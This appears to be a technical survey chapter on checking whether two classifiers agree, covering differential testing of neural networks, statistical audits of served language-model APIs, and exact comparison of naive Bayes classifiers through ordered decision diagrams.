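The bound gives no protection against people who choose their inputs. If a spammer finds one message that the old filter blocks and the new one lets through, they can send a million copies of it, and the filters will disagree on every copy even if they rarely disagree on other people's messages.

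The model's supplier can also be the opponent. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a provider that recognizes well-known benchmark questions, answers them with the genuine model and uses a cheaper one for everything else. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that someone who controls a model can alter it in a way that no efficient test can detect just by querying the model.

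Methods that use the models' internal structure can establish more than testing on sampled inputs. Some decision diagrams allow a randomized comparison that detects any difference with high probability. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) combines bounds with probability to certify that two networks' outputs stay within a tolerance on a stated share of inputs.

### Searching for disagreements

The models agree on most randomly sampled inputs, so differential testing searches directly for inputs where they disagree. The idea comes from software engineering, where testers run several programs with the same purpose on the same input. If the outputs differ, at least one program probably has a bug.

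Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, applied this idea to neural networks. Their method starts from a seed, an input that all the networks put in the same class c. It picks one network, j, and changes the input x to increase

Σ (k ≠ j) F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ f(x).

Here F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c, and f(x) is the output of a neuron that earlier tests have not activated. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative weights of the terms. The first term keeps the other networks' probabilities for class c high, the second lowers network j's probability for it, and the third steers the search toward inputs that activate the unused neuron.

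The program follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input increases this quantity fastest. It takes a step, recomputes the gradient and repeats until the classifiers' decisions differ. Extra rules keep the inputs realistic. For photographs, the program may change only the brightness or cover small areas. For Android apps, it may only add entries to the file that lists an app's components and permissions, so that the app still works.

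Pei and colleagues tested three networks on each of five tasks, with 2,000 seeds per run:

| Task | Disagreements found per network |
|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 827 to 1,968 |
| General photographs | 1,969 to 1,996 |
| Steering a car | 1,720 to 1,930 |
| Malicious PDF files | 789 to 1,253 |
| Malicious Android apps | 2,000 |

On average, the program found a disagreement within one second on a laptop. In one case, a driving network correctly steered left when given a road photograph but steered right, into the guardrail, when given a slightly darker copy.

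The program constructed these inputs to cause disagreement, so the yields are not disagreement rates. They don't count distinct faults either. Pei and colleagues point out that tiny changes to one such image can produce many more that cause disagreement for the same reason. In one run on handwritten digits, adding the third term reduced the number of disagreements from 871 to 776 but made the images more varied.

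Computing gradients requires access to a network's internals, which software for running compressed models often doesn't provide. DiffChaser, which Xiaofei Xie and colleagues published in 2019, uses only the models' outputs. It makes many altered copies of a seed input, combines them and keeps those on which a model is least certain, since these lie close to a decision boundary. In *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (2021), Tian, Zhang and colleagues found DiffChaser slow and proposed DFLARE, which makes one change at a time. DFLARE favors changes that increase the difference between the two models' outputs or produce outputs unlike any seen before.

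They tested it on 21 pairs of original and compressed image classifiers. It found a disagreement from every seed, in an average of 0.52 seconds and 25 queries. DiffChaser needed about 52 seconds and 3,600 queries when it succeeded. For three of the networks, stored with 8-bit numbers, Tian and colleagues also counted the flips on an ordinary test set:

| Network | Flips among 10,000 test images | Seeds from which DFLARE found a disagreement | Average queries per seed |
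|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 (digits) | 9 | 100% | 84 |
| LeNet-5 (digits) | 5 | 100% | 117 |
| ResNet-20 (small photographs) | 62 | 100% | 30 |

For LeNet-5, the exact interval for the disagreement rate is 0.02% to 0.12%, so disagreements are rare among ordinary images. Yet a short series of edits to any of the seeds leads to one. This can happen if compression shifts a decision boundary slightly, so that the models disagree only in a thin region between the old boundary and the new one. Random images seldom fall in that region, but a gradual path from one class to another has to cross both boundaries and therefore passes through it.

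An edited image may not resemble anything a user would submit. *DiffGAN* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a generative network, which turns a list of numbers into a realistic image. The method searches over these numbers instead of the pixels, and favors images that the two classifiers disagree on and that differ from those already found. On eight pairs of classifiers, it found about four times as many disagreements as an earlier method in the same amount of time, and more of its images were valid.

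Images designed to fool a single classifier are much less useful for finding disagreements between two. Aghababaeyan and colleagues cite an experiment in which only 18 of 10,000 such images made an original model and its compressed version disagree.

A search that finds no disagreement does not show that two classifiers are equivalent, although a single counterexample shows that they are not. On three large photograph classifiers, DFLARE found disagreements from every seed, while DiffChaser found them from only 12% to 21% of seeds. When Tian and colleagues simplified DFLARE's scoring rule, its success rate on the 8-bit LeNet-5 fell from 100% to 39%, even though the disagreements were still there. Pei and colleagues warn that their method may find nothing in a reasonable time if two networks have very similar decision boundaries. A failed search also doesn't provide a 3/n bound, because its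 inputs are not random draws from a stated distribution.

How hard it is to find a disagreement can still help rank candidates. Tian and colleagues altered between 10% and 50% of the parameters in three networks. The more parameters they changed, the fewer queries DFLARE needed to find a disagreement. They also pruned a network in 13 different ways. The pruned versions had nearly the same accuracy, between 86.24% and 86.37%, but disagreements were much harder to find in some than in others.

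### Testing whether a served language model is the one advertised

Many people use language models that another company runs, so they can see the text that comes back from a prompt but not the model itself. The provider can save money by quantizing the model or by sending some requests to a cheaper one.

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so two runs of the same model can give different answers, and a mismatch doesn't prove that two models differ. A two-sample test instead checks whether two models produce answers with the same probabilities. It collects answers from the served model and from a trusted copy, then checks whether they differ more than chance would explain. The test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference.

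Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token (a word or part of a word). Their statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, is

average similarity within the trusted sample + average similarity within the served sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples.

If both samples come from the same distribution, the result should be close to zero. To judge whether it is too large, one can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and see how often chance alone produces a value as high.

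Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models, using 25 prompts, an average of ten answers to each, and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit versions. They also tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than a dollar. On one task, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's published model about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

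A larger sample can't always make up for an unsuitable measure. Two different distributions can have the same token frequencies at every position, and a statistic that compares only those frequencies would then be zero on average. The test's power also depends on which change the auditor is looking for. Cai and colleagues found that the same kind of test had a power below 0.2 against quantized versions of smaller models. They also trained text classifiers to tell 8-bit models from the originals, but the classifiers were right only about 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

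Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, request only one answer from the API for each of 100 prompts. For each prompt, they also generate 100 answers from a trusted copy of the model and rank the API's answer among them by how unexpected its words are under the trusted copy. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so the 100 ranks should be spread evenly.

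The test's power, averaged over every possible share of substituted answers from none to all, was between 0.39 and 0.64 against 4-bit versions of three models. Against 8-bit versions, it was 0.05 for two models and 0.13 for the third. The test has a false-alarm rate of about 5%, so a power of 0.05 is what chance would produce. An audit that raises no alarm is therefore almost no evidence against 8-bit quantization.

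A test can also detect a difference that is trivial. One provider left out the space at the start of each answer, and the MMD test flagged that provider every time. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the flagging rate fell to 21%.

Honest providers also differ in more important ways, such as how much randomness they allow and whether they penalize repeated words. An auditor who compares a service with one fixed setup may mistake these choices for substitution. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests against 16 to 19 legitimate setups at once. It measures how unlikely each answer is under the advertised model, adjusts for the service's apparent level of randomness, and counts the answers that remain extreme. It flags a service only if the count is higher than any of the legitimate setups would normally produce.

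On 26 apparently honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. The table gives the test's power when a provider secretly answers some requests for Qwen3.8-27B with the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, in short answers:

| Share of requests substituted | 100 requests | 200 requests | 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| 25% | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.96 |

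At a 10% share, only about 20 of 200 answers come from the substitute, and most of those look normal. The test did better against less similar models, detecting 10% substitution by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash almost every time with 200 requests. When Mei and colleagues calibrated the MMD and rank tests to accept the same legitimate setups, both had zero power against 10% substitution by the previous Qwen release. Their own test also had little power on long answers from one deployment of that release, never exceeding 0.07 even with 400 requests and 25% substitution.

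Replacing a model completely is much easier to detect. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use five prompts that ask a model to pick an item from a short list, such as a number or a color. Models differ in how often they pick each item, so 50 answers to each prompt can help identify the model. For each prompt, a chi-squared test compares the counts with 1,000 stored answers from the genuine model, and a final step combines the five results. For the four advertised models they studied in detail, this method was correct more than 99.5% of the time and cost $0.003 to $0.048 per audit. Changing a service's settings could still make the test flag a genuine model, and a provider that recognized the prompts could evade detection by sending them to the real model.

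*KBF* (2026) reports detecting all 155 substitutions, with no false alarms in 16 checks of genuine services. If those 16 checks were independent, the calculation behind the rule of three shows that the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17%.

The number of requests an audit needs depends on which model the provider has substituted and how often, and the auditor knows neither in advance. The method in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) therefore starts with a small pilot to estimate how hard the audit will be, and reuses the pilot's answers in the main test.

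If the provider cooperates, the auditor can use a more direct check. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts tests of distributions with checks in which the provider and the auditor use the same sampling seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. The auditor can run the trusted copy with that seed and compare its individual answers with the provider's, allowing for small differences caused by rounding.

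## Turning a naive Bayes classifier into a decision diagram

Proving that two classifiers agree on every input requires using the structure of the models, because testing on samples can't prove it. Naive Bayes classifiers have an especially simple structure. Chan and Darwiche used it to convert any naive Bayes classifier with discrete features and two classes into an ordered decision diagram (ODD), a graph that tests the features in one fixed order and ends in a class. To classify an input, a user starts at the top node and follows the edges that match the input's feature values. The diagram always gives the same class as the original classifier, and the user doesn't have to calculate any probabilities.

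Researchers call this conversion "compilation." If two classifiers have diagrams with the same feature order, a computer can compare the diagrams in time proportional to their combined size. An exact comparison is therefore practical if the diagrams are small enough and don't take too long to build.

### Weights of evidence

The weights in the pregnancy example add up because, under the naive Bayes assumption, the odds of class c given an input e = (e₁, …, eₙ) are a product with one factor for each feature:

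Pr(c | e) / Pr(not c | e) = [Pr(c) / Pr(not c)] × [Pr(e₁ | c) / Pr(e₁ | not c)] × … × [Pr(eₙ | c) / Pr(eₙ | not c)]

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Chan and Darwiche write log O(c | e) for the log-odds, which is log[Pr(c | e) / (1 − Pr(c | e))]. (Their printed definition leaves out the "log" on the right-hand side, but their calculations include it.) The sum is

log O(c | e) = log O(c) + w(e₁) + … + w(eₙ), where w(eᵢ) = log[Pr(eᵢ | c) / Pr(eᵢ | not c)].

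The first term is the prior log-odds, and w(eᵢ) is the weight of evidence from the value eᵢ. The classifier outputs "yes" if the total is at least ρ = log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability threshold.

In the pregnancy example, the prior log-odds are 1.901 and ρ is 2.197. To three decimal places, the weights are:

| Test | Weight if positive | Weight if negative |
|---|---|---|
| Urine | 1.920 | −1.196 |
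| Blood | 1.798 | −0.910 |
| Scan | 4.500 | −2.293 |

### How far the prior can move

Since a new prior changes the log-odds of every input by the same amount, δ, Chan and Darwiche need only two margins to find out which values of δ are safe. The margin α is the lowest log-odds of any input classified as "yes", and β is the highest log-odds of any input classified as "no". Every "yes" survives if α + δ ≥ ρ, and every "no" survives if β + δ < ρ. All decisions therefore stay the same exactly when

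log O(c) + ρ − α ≤ new prior log-odds < log O(c) + ρ − β.

This range is the equivalence interval. It includes its lower end but not its upper end, because a total exactly at the threshold counts as "yes". In the example, α = 3.327 and β = 0.619, so the interval is [0.772, 3.479). In probabilities, this is the range [0.684, 0.970) given earlier.

Outside that range, at least one decision changes. As the prior rises from 0 to 1, the inputs switch from "no" to "yes" one at a time and never switch back:

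| Urine | Blood | Scan | Prior at which the decision becomes "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | 0.002 |
| + | − | + | 0.035 |
| − | + | + | 0.052 |
| − | − | + | 0.451 |
| + | + | − | 0.684 |
| + | − | − | 0.970 |
| − | + | − | 0.980 |
| − | − | − | 0.999 |

The eight switching points divide the possible priors into nine ranges, each with its own decision function. Chan and Darwiche prove that, in general, changing the prior can produce at most one more decision function than there are inputs. For eight inputs, that is at most nine of the 256 possible ways to assign "yes" or "no", which is why their diagrams stay fairly small.

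The table also shows where any two versions with different priors disagree. Only one switching point, 0.684, lies between 0.87 and 0.60, so retraining the hospital's model changed the classification of only one input.

Models with many features usually have much narrower equivalence intervals. If the log-odds of the billion or so inputs of a 30-feature model span a range of 100, neighboring values are on average a ten-millionth apart, so even a slight change in the prior is likely to flip the classification of at least one input. For such models, finding which inputs flip, and how many, is often more useful than testing whether any do.

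### Changing one feature's weights

A similar result covers a change to a single feature, such as a new brand of urine test. Each value eᵢ of the feature has its own margins, α(eᵢ) and β(eᵢ), which Chan and Darwiche calculate in the same way but only from inputs that contain that value. The decisions all stay the same exactly when every value's new weight satisfies

w(eᵢ) + ρ − α(eᵢ) ≤ new weight < w(eᵢ) + ρ − β(eᵢ).

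For the urine test, the weight of a positive result can lie anywhere in [0.791, 3.498), and that of a negative result anywhere in [−3.294, 0.791), without changing any decision. A positive result must therefore be at least 2.2 times, but less than 33 times, as likely in a pregnant patient as in one who is not pregnant. If the ratio were lower, positive urine and blood results would no longer outweigh a negative scan, and if it were higher, a positive urine result alone would outweigh the other two tests. The improved urine test described earlier changed no decisions because its weights, 2.890 and −2.251, are inside these intervals.

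Chan and Darwiche also count the decision functions that a new urine test could produce. After each of its two results, the classifier could follow any of five rules for the remaining tests, which gives 25 combinations. However, the two results can't both be evidence for pregnancy or both be evidence against it, so at most 17 combinations are possible.

These intervals apply when one table of probabilities changes and the others stay fixed, but retraining usually changes all of them. In that case, no input can cross the threshold if the absolute change in the prior plus the sum of each feature's largest absolute weight change is smaller than both gaps, ρ − β and α − ρ. If the total is larger than the smaller gap, this check is inconclusive. Rounding the example's prior and weights to one decimal place changes each by at most 0.05, so the total is at most 0.2. The smaller gap is 1.130, so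 rounding changes no decisions.

In *Fine-Tuning the Odds in Bayesian Networks*, Salmani and Katoen (2021) let several parameters vary at once. They adapt the pregnancy example to cows and look for replacement urine and blood tests that reduce the probability of pregnancy after two negative results from 0.45 to below 0.2. Their method divides the pairs of false-negative rates into those that meet the target and those that don't, leaving some undecided if the user wants only an approximate answer. The target limits one probability for one set of test results, whereas testing equivalence requires comparing the two classifiers' decisions on every input.

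### The compilation algorithm

Suppose a patient's urine test is positive. The blood test and the scan then form a smaller naive Bayes classifier with the same weights and a prior of 1.901 + 1.920 = 3.821. If the urine test is negative, they form another small classifier with a prior of 0.705. The two classifiers differ only in their priors, so they make the same decisions exactly when the prior of one lies in the equivalence interval of the other. In that case, a single node in the diagram can represent both.

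Chan and Darwiche's algorithm applies this idea at every level. It starts with two end nodes, "yes" with the interval [ρ, ∞) and "no" with the interval (−∞, ρ). It then searches depth first, which means that it follows one branch to the end before backing up to try the next. At a node where the log-odds so far are v, the algorithm takes these steps for each value of the feature being tested:

1. Add the value's weight to v.
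2. Look among the stored nodes at the next level for one whose interval contains the new total.
3. If there is one, draw an edge to it. Otherwise, build a new node by repeating these steps from the new total, and draw an edge to that.

When the node has an edge for every value, the algorithm calculates the node's own interval and stores the node for reuse. A prior x belongs to the interval if, for every value e, x + w(e) lies in the interval of the node that e leads to. In symbols,

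I(node) = the intersection, over all values e, of { x : x + w(e) ∈ I(child for e) }.

The algorithm works out the intervals from the end nodes upward, without listing the inputs. The top node's interval is the equivalence interval of the whole classifier. Intervals at the same level never overlap, because one prior can't produce two different decision functions. The algorithm can therefore find the right node by binary search, which halves the list of candidates at each step.

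With more than two classes, the diagram needs one end node per class, and each interval becomes a region whose dimension is one less than the number of classes. Chan and Darwiche describe this extension but do not test it.

### Building the diagram for the pregnancy tests

The algorithm builds five test nodes when the features are ordered urine, blood, scan. The table lists the nodes in the order the search first reaches them. The calculations use unrounded weights, so some last digits differ by one from sums of the rounded figures.

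| Node | Results so far | Log-odds | If positive, go to | If negative, go to | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urine | none | 1.901 | Blood 1 | Blood 2 | [0.772, 3.479) |
| Blood 1 | urine + | 3.821 | Scan 1 | Scan 2 | [2.692, 5.399) |
| Scan 1 | urine +, blood + | 5.619 | yes | yes | [4.490, ∞) |
| Scan 2 | urine +, blood − | 2.912 | yes | no | [−2.303, 4.490) |
| Blood 2 | urine − | 0.705 | Scan 2 | Scan 2 | [−1.393, 2.692) |

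The search begins with positive urine and blood tests, which bring the log-odds to 5.619. A positive scan then raises them to 10.119, and a negative one lowers them to 3.327. Both values exceed 2.197, so both edges from Scan 1 lead to "yes".

The algorithm then backs up and tries a negative blood test, which gives 2.912. This is outside Scan 1's interval, so the algorithm creates Scan 2. A positive scan now gives 7.411, which means "yes", and a negative one gives 0.619, which means "no".

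Next, the algorithm tries a negative urine test, which gives 0.705. This is outside Blood 1's interval, so it creates Blood 2. A positive blood test brings the total to 2.503 and a negative one to −0.205. Both are inside Scan 2's interval, so both edges lead to that existing node and the search ends. The algorithm has computed the final log-odds of only four of the eight inputs, skipping the four that begin with a negative urine test.

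The intervals come from solving inequalities. At Scan 2, a prior x must lead to "yes" after a positive scan, so x + 4.500 ≥ 2.197, and to "no" after a negative one, so x − 2.293 < 2.197. The interval is therefore [−2.303, 4.490). At Blood 1, x + 1.798 must fall in Scan 1's interval and x − 0.910 in Scan 2's, which gives [2.692, 5.399). The same calculation at the top gives [0.772, 3.479), which matches the interval that Chan and Darwiche found by listing all eight inputs. Subtracting the prior, 1.901, from the intervals of Blood 1 and Blood 2 gives the ranges for the urine test's weights.

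Two of the five nodes, Scan 1 and Blood 2, don't affect the decision, since each one's two edges lead to the same place. Removing them leaves three tests. The urine test comes first. If it is positive, the blood test is next, and the answer is "yes" if that is positive too. In every other case, the answer depends on the scan.

When the hospital retrained the model, the prior fell to 0.60 and the prior log-odds to 0.405. A positive urine test now raises the log-odds to only 2.326, which lies in the interval of Blood 2 instead of Blood 1. Both urine results therefore lead to the same node, and from that node on, only the scan affects the classification.

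### Bounds on size and running time

Two limits apply to the number of nodes at each level. After k features, there can't be more nodes than there are combinations of values for those features. There also can't be more nodes than there are decision functions for the remaining features, which is at most the number of their combinations plus one. With yes/no features, level k therefore has at most

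min(2^k, 2^(n−k) + 1)

nodes. The first limit doubles with each level and the second roughly halves, so the diagram is widest near the middle, where each is about 2^(n/2). For the three pregnancy tests, the limits for the four levels are 1, 2, 3 and 2, a total of 8. The diagram above has 7 nodes, including the two end nodes.

If each feature has at most b values, the number of nodes grows no faster than b^(n/2), and the running time no faster than n·b^(n/2). The extra factor of n comes from the binary searches. Listing every input would take b^n steps, so the algorithm, though still exponential, can handle about twice as many features as listing can before it becomes too slow. Chan and Darwiche estimate that it can handle up to 50 features in practice. With 50 yes/no features, there are about 10^15 inputs, and the bound is about 100 million nodes.

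Chubarian and Turán point out in *Interpretability of Bayesian Network Classifiers* that Hosaka and colleagues had already proved the 2^(n/2) bound for linear threshold functions, which add up weighted yes/no inputs and compare the total with a threshold. A naive Bayes classifier with yes/no features is one such function. Shih and colleagues later described a simpler version of Chan and Darwiche's algorithm that builds the diagram one level at a time. This version has the same bounds but may be less efficient in practice.

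An exact diagram requires precise arithmetic, because a rounding error could put an input on the wrong side of the threshold. Chubarian and Turán note that if each probability in the model is nonzero and has d binary digits, weights with a number of digits proportional to n × d are precise enough. They can replace any zeros with numbers small enough to leave every decision unchanged.

### How large the diagrams were in practice

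Chan and Darwiche first tested the algorithm on random classifiers with yes/no features and a threshold of 0.5. They generated 100 classifiers for each number of features and tried three feature orders: random, most to least influential, and least to most influential. They measured a feature's influence by the difference between its two weights. In the pregnancy example, the difference is 6.79 for the scan, 3.12 for the urine test and 2.71 for the blood test. The last three columns give the average number of nodes.

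| Features | Inputs | Upper bound on nodes | Random order | Most influential first | Least influential first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 99 | 64 | 56 | 51 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 518 | 347 | 270 | 263 |
| 20 | 10^6 | 3,080 | 2,032 | 1,541 | 1,531 |
| 25 | 3 × 10^7 | 16,395 | 11,968 | 8,753 | 8,740 |
| 30 | 10^9 | 98,317 | 66,160 | 50,116 | 50,100 |

With 30 features, there are about a billion possible inputs, but the diagram averages 50,100 nodes in the best ordering. Sorting the features in either direction gives a diagram about half the size of the upper bound, compared with two-thirds for a random order. Sorting doesn't slow the exponential growth, since both the bound and the sorted diagrams grow about 32 times larger between 20 and 30 features.

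Classifiers trained on real data often had much smaller diagrams than the bound allows. Chan and Darwiche trained naive Bayes models on public datasets, many of which have features with more than two values. For each model, they tried 100 random orders and the two sorted ones. The table gives the smallest diagram they found.

| Dataset | Features | Inputs | Upper bound on nodes | Smallest diagram |
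|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 9 | 19,683 | 247 | 58 |
| Votes in Congress | 16 | 65,536 | 774 | 396 |
| Heart scans (SPECT) | 22 | 4 × 10^6 | 6,153 | 609 |
| Breast cancer | 9 | 10^9 | 21,117 | 4,405 |
| Hepatitis | 19 | 2 × 10^10 | 46,794 | 9,644 |
| Chess endgames | 36 | 10^11 | 917,488 | 59,905 |
| Mushrooms | 22 | 10^14 | 10^8 | 43,638 |

The mushroom classifier has 10^14 possible inputs, but its decision diagram has 43,638 nodes, over 2,000 times fewer than the bound. Chan and Darwiche attribute such results to probability tables that are mostly zeros and ones. If a feature value never occurs in one class, observing it determines the decision regardless of the other features, so many partial inputs can share a node.

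Building a diagram of about 60,000 nodes took less than five seconds on 2003 computers. The choice of order had a modest effect, since the largest diagram for each dataset was at most about twice the size of the smallest. Removing nodes whose edges all lead to the same node eliminated two of the seven nodes in the pregnancy example, but usually reduced these larger diagrams by less than 5%.

Shih and colleagues also compiled a naive Bayes classifier for the votes data, which predicts a member of Congress's party from 16 votes. Their diagram had 630 nodes, compared with Chan and Darwiche's 396. The size depends on the trained parameters and the feature order, so two models trained for the same task can have quite different diagrams.

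These experiments measured only the size of the diagrams and the time needed to build them. Chan and Darwiche suggest using the diagrams to check whether two learning algorithms produced the same classifier, but they report no comparison of two trained classifiers. Their results suggest such comparisons would be practical for models like these, but don't show how often real models are equivalent or how many inputs they disagree on.

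### Why the worst case stays hard

In the pregnancy example, let u, b and s equal 1 for a positive test and 0 for a negative one. The classifier answers "yes" exactly when

3.12u + 2.71b + 6.79s ≥ 4.69.

The rule u + b + 2s ≥ 2 gives the same eight decisions, even though its weights look nothing like the originals. Abío, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues (2014), in *A New Look at BDDs for Pseudo-Boolean Constraints*, give a more striking pair:

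3x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₃ ≤ 5

30001x₁ + 19999x₂ + 39998x₃ ≤ 50007

Under both rules, x₃ can't be 1 if x₁ or x₂ is 1. To tell whether two rules are equivalent, one has to find which sums the weights can form, because comparing the weights themselves isn't enough.

If all the weights are whole numbers, the rules "sum at least t" and "sum at least t + 1" disagree only on inputs whose weights sum to t. They are therefore equivalent exactly when no subset of the weights adds up to t. For example, the weights 3, 5 and 9 can form the sums 0, 3, 5, 8, 9, 12, 14 and 17. No subset adds up to 10, so "at least 10" and "at least 11" are equivalent. "At least 12" and "at least 13" disagree on one input, which has only the first and third features present.

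Deciding whether some subset of a list of numbers has a given sum is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. A fast equivalence test for naive Bayes classifiers would solve it quickly, because it can be reduced to comparing two classifiers with the same weights but different thresholds. Lowering a classifier's prior log-odds has the same effect as raising its threshold, so testing equivalence is hard even for two classifiers that differ only in their priors.

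Dividing these large whole-number weights and the threshold by the same positive number can bring the classifier's probabilities into an ordinary range without changing any decisions. Placing the threshold halfway between two possible sums leaves room for rounding.

Counting the disagreements is also hard. The inputs on which the two rules disagree are exactly the subsets that sum to t. *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (2026) shows that counting such subsets is #P-complete, which makes it at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP.

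Shih and colleagues prove that compilation is NP-hard using a related problem, number partitioning, which is to decide whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. They build a classifier with a prior of 0.5 in which each number aᵢ becomes a feature that adds aᵢ to the log-odds if present and subtracts aᵢ if absent. Flipping every feature of an input therefore reverses the sign of its log-odds. If no equal split exists, no input has log-odds of zero, so exactly half the inputs have positive log-odds. If an equal split exists, some inputs have log-odds of zero, so fewer than half have positive log-odds.

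The numbers 3, 5 and 8 can be split into two groups with equal sums, since 3 + 5 = 8, and only three of the eight inputs give a sum above zero. Counting the "yes" inputs of a finished diagram is fast, so a fast way to build the diagram would also be a fast way to solve the puzzle.

Some classifiers have very large diagrams in every feature order. Suppose a classifier uses the rule "sum at most K", and every partial input over the first few features can be completed to a sum of exactly K. Two partial inputs with different sums then can't share a node, because the completion that brings the smaller sum to K takes the larger one past K. The diagram therefore needs at least one node after those features for each distinct partial sum.

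Some naive Bayes classifiers have large decision diagrams whatever the order of the features. Hosaka and colleagues found a family of such rules in 1994. Abío and colleagues give a simpler proof that, with 4n² features, the diagram has at least 2^n nodes. Takenaga and colleagues later proved a lower bound that, according to Chubarian and Turán, is close to exponential in the number of features.

These examples need very large weights. If the weights are small whole numbers, few sums are possible, so many partial inputs share a node. With 50 yes/no features and weights no larger than 100, the sums span at most 5,001 values, so the diagram has at most about 250,000 nodes, compared with the general bound of 100 million. Rounding a trained model's weights to two digits would keep the diagram this small, but the rounded model might make different decisions from the original.

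Chubarian and Turán avoid the exponential growth by allowing a small error. For any ε > 0, they build a diagram that disagrees with a naive Bayes classifier with probability at most ε on inputs drawn from the classifier's own distribution. The diagram's size and construction time are polynomial in the number of features, the precision of the probabilities and 1/ε. *Polynomial Threshold Functions of Bounded Tree-Width* (2025) extends this approach to more complex Bayesian networks.

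Approximate diagrams can't prove decision equivalence, because the classifiers may disagree only on inputs that the diagrams get wrong. They can still help estimate the disagreement rate. If each diagram disagrees with its classifier with probability at most ε under the same input distribution, the classifiers' disagreement rate is within 2ε of the diagrams' rate.

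## Comparing two decision diagrams and extracting the disagreements

Two diagrams can look different and still give the same result on every input. For example, the diagram built earlier for the pregnancy tests has seven nodes, but two of them have no effect on the result. A program that compares two classifiers therefore first puts their diagrams into a standard form.

A diagram is reduced if no node's edges all lead to the same node and no two nodes are the roots of identical subdiagrams. Bryant's 1986 paper *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* proved that, for a given feature order, every function of yes/no features has exactly one reduced diagram, and any other diagram for that function in that order has more nodes. This uniqueness makes the reduced diagram a canonical form.

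The proof is by induction on the number of features that affect the decision. If none do, the decision is always the same, and the reduced diagram is a single end node. Otherwise, the top node must test the first feature, in the order, that affects the decision, because a node testing an earlier feature would lead to the same place for either value. The diagrams below the top node depend on fewer features, so by induction each has only one reduced form, and so does the whole diagram.

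Reduction starts at the end nodes and works upward, merging duplicate nodes and deleting any node whose edges all lead to the same node. To compare two reduced diagrams, a program starts at their top nodes and follows matching edges. The models are decision equivalent exactly when every pair of nodes reached this way matches. Chan and Darwiche give the running time as O(s + s′) for diagrams with s and s′ nodes.

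The comparison can be even faster. *Probabilistic Representation and Manipulation of Boolean Functions Using Free Boolean Diagrams* (Shen, 1994) describes software that stores all its diagrams in one table and searches the table before creating a node. Two equivalent classifiers then share a top node, so the program only has to compare the two top nodes.

In the pregnancy example, the retrained model and the model that uses only the scan both reduce to a single scan node, which proves they are equivalent. The reference model reduces to three test nodes, so it is not equivalent to either.

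Bryant used this method to check whether designs for a processor's arithmetic and logic unit matched their specification. The 64-bit design has about 2 × 10^40 possible inputs, but its largest diagram had 2,897 nodes. Building the diagrams and proving that the design matched its specification took 96 minutes on a 1980s computer.

### Building the product diagram

If two classifiers are not equivalent, the next step is to find where they disagree. The product diagram, or XOR diagram, outputs 1 on inputs where their decisions differ and 0 everywhere else. Bryant's method builds it by moving through both diagrams at once. Write f and g for the two decision functions and f ⊕ g for the function that the product diagram computes. For any feature x,

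f ⊕ g = (f with x = 1) ⊕ (g with x = 1) if x = 1, and (f with x = 0) ⊕ (g with x = 0) if x = 0.

Starting from the two top nodes, the program handles each pair of nodes as follows:

1. If both are end nodes, return 0 if their classes match and 1 if they differ.
2. If the cache already holds a result for this pair, return it.
3. Otherwise, choose whichever of the two nodes' features comes first in the order. For each value of that feature, follow the matching edge in any diagram whose current node tests it, stay at the current node in the other, and repeat these steps with the new pair.
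4. Create a node that leads to the results, and store it in the cache.

The program then reduces the finished diagram.

The reduced reference diagram outputs "yes" if the urine and blood tests are both positive, and otherwise goes to the scan node. The retrained diagram's only decision node is the scan. The table shows the node pairs that the program expands, with the reference model's node first.

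| Pair | Feature | If positive | If negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Urine, Scan) | Urine | (Blood, Scan) | (Scan, Scan) |
| (Blood, Scan) | Blood | (yes, Scan) | (Scan, Scan) |
| (yes, Scan) | Scan | (yes, yes): 0 | (yes, no): 1 |
| (Scan, Scan) | Scan | (yes, yes): 0 | (no, no): 0 |

Both results for (Scan, Scan) are 0, so reduction replaces that node with the end node 0. The program reaches this pair twice but expands it only once, because the second time it finds the result in the cache. The remaining diagram has one path to 1: urine positive, blood positive, scan negative. The two models disagree only on this input.

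The cache ensures that the program expands each pair at most once, so the running time is at most proportional to s × s′. Without it, the time could grow exponentially with the number of features. In the example, the program visits seven of the 5 × 3 = 15 possible pairs. Bryant found that 40% to 50% of cache searches succeeded in practice.

For two diagrams the size of the mushroom classifier's, with 43,638 nodes each, the bound is still about 1.9 billion pairs. Bryant gives a family of functions for which the combined diagram has half as many nodes as the product of the two sizes, but never saw the worst-case running time unless the result was also large. Testing equivalence takes much less time than this worst case, so it makes sense to do it first.

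### Reading the product diagram

Every test node in a reduced product diagram has a path to 1. A program can therefore find a counterexample by walking down from the top and avoiding edges that lead directly to 0. With n features, this takes at most n steps.

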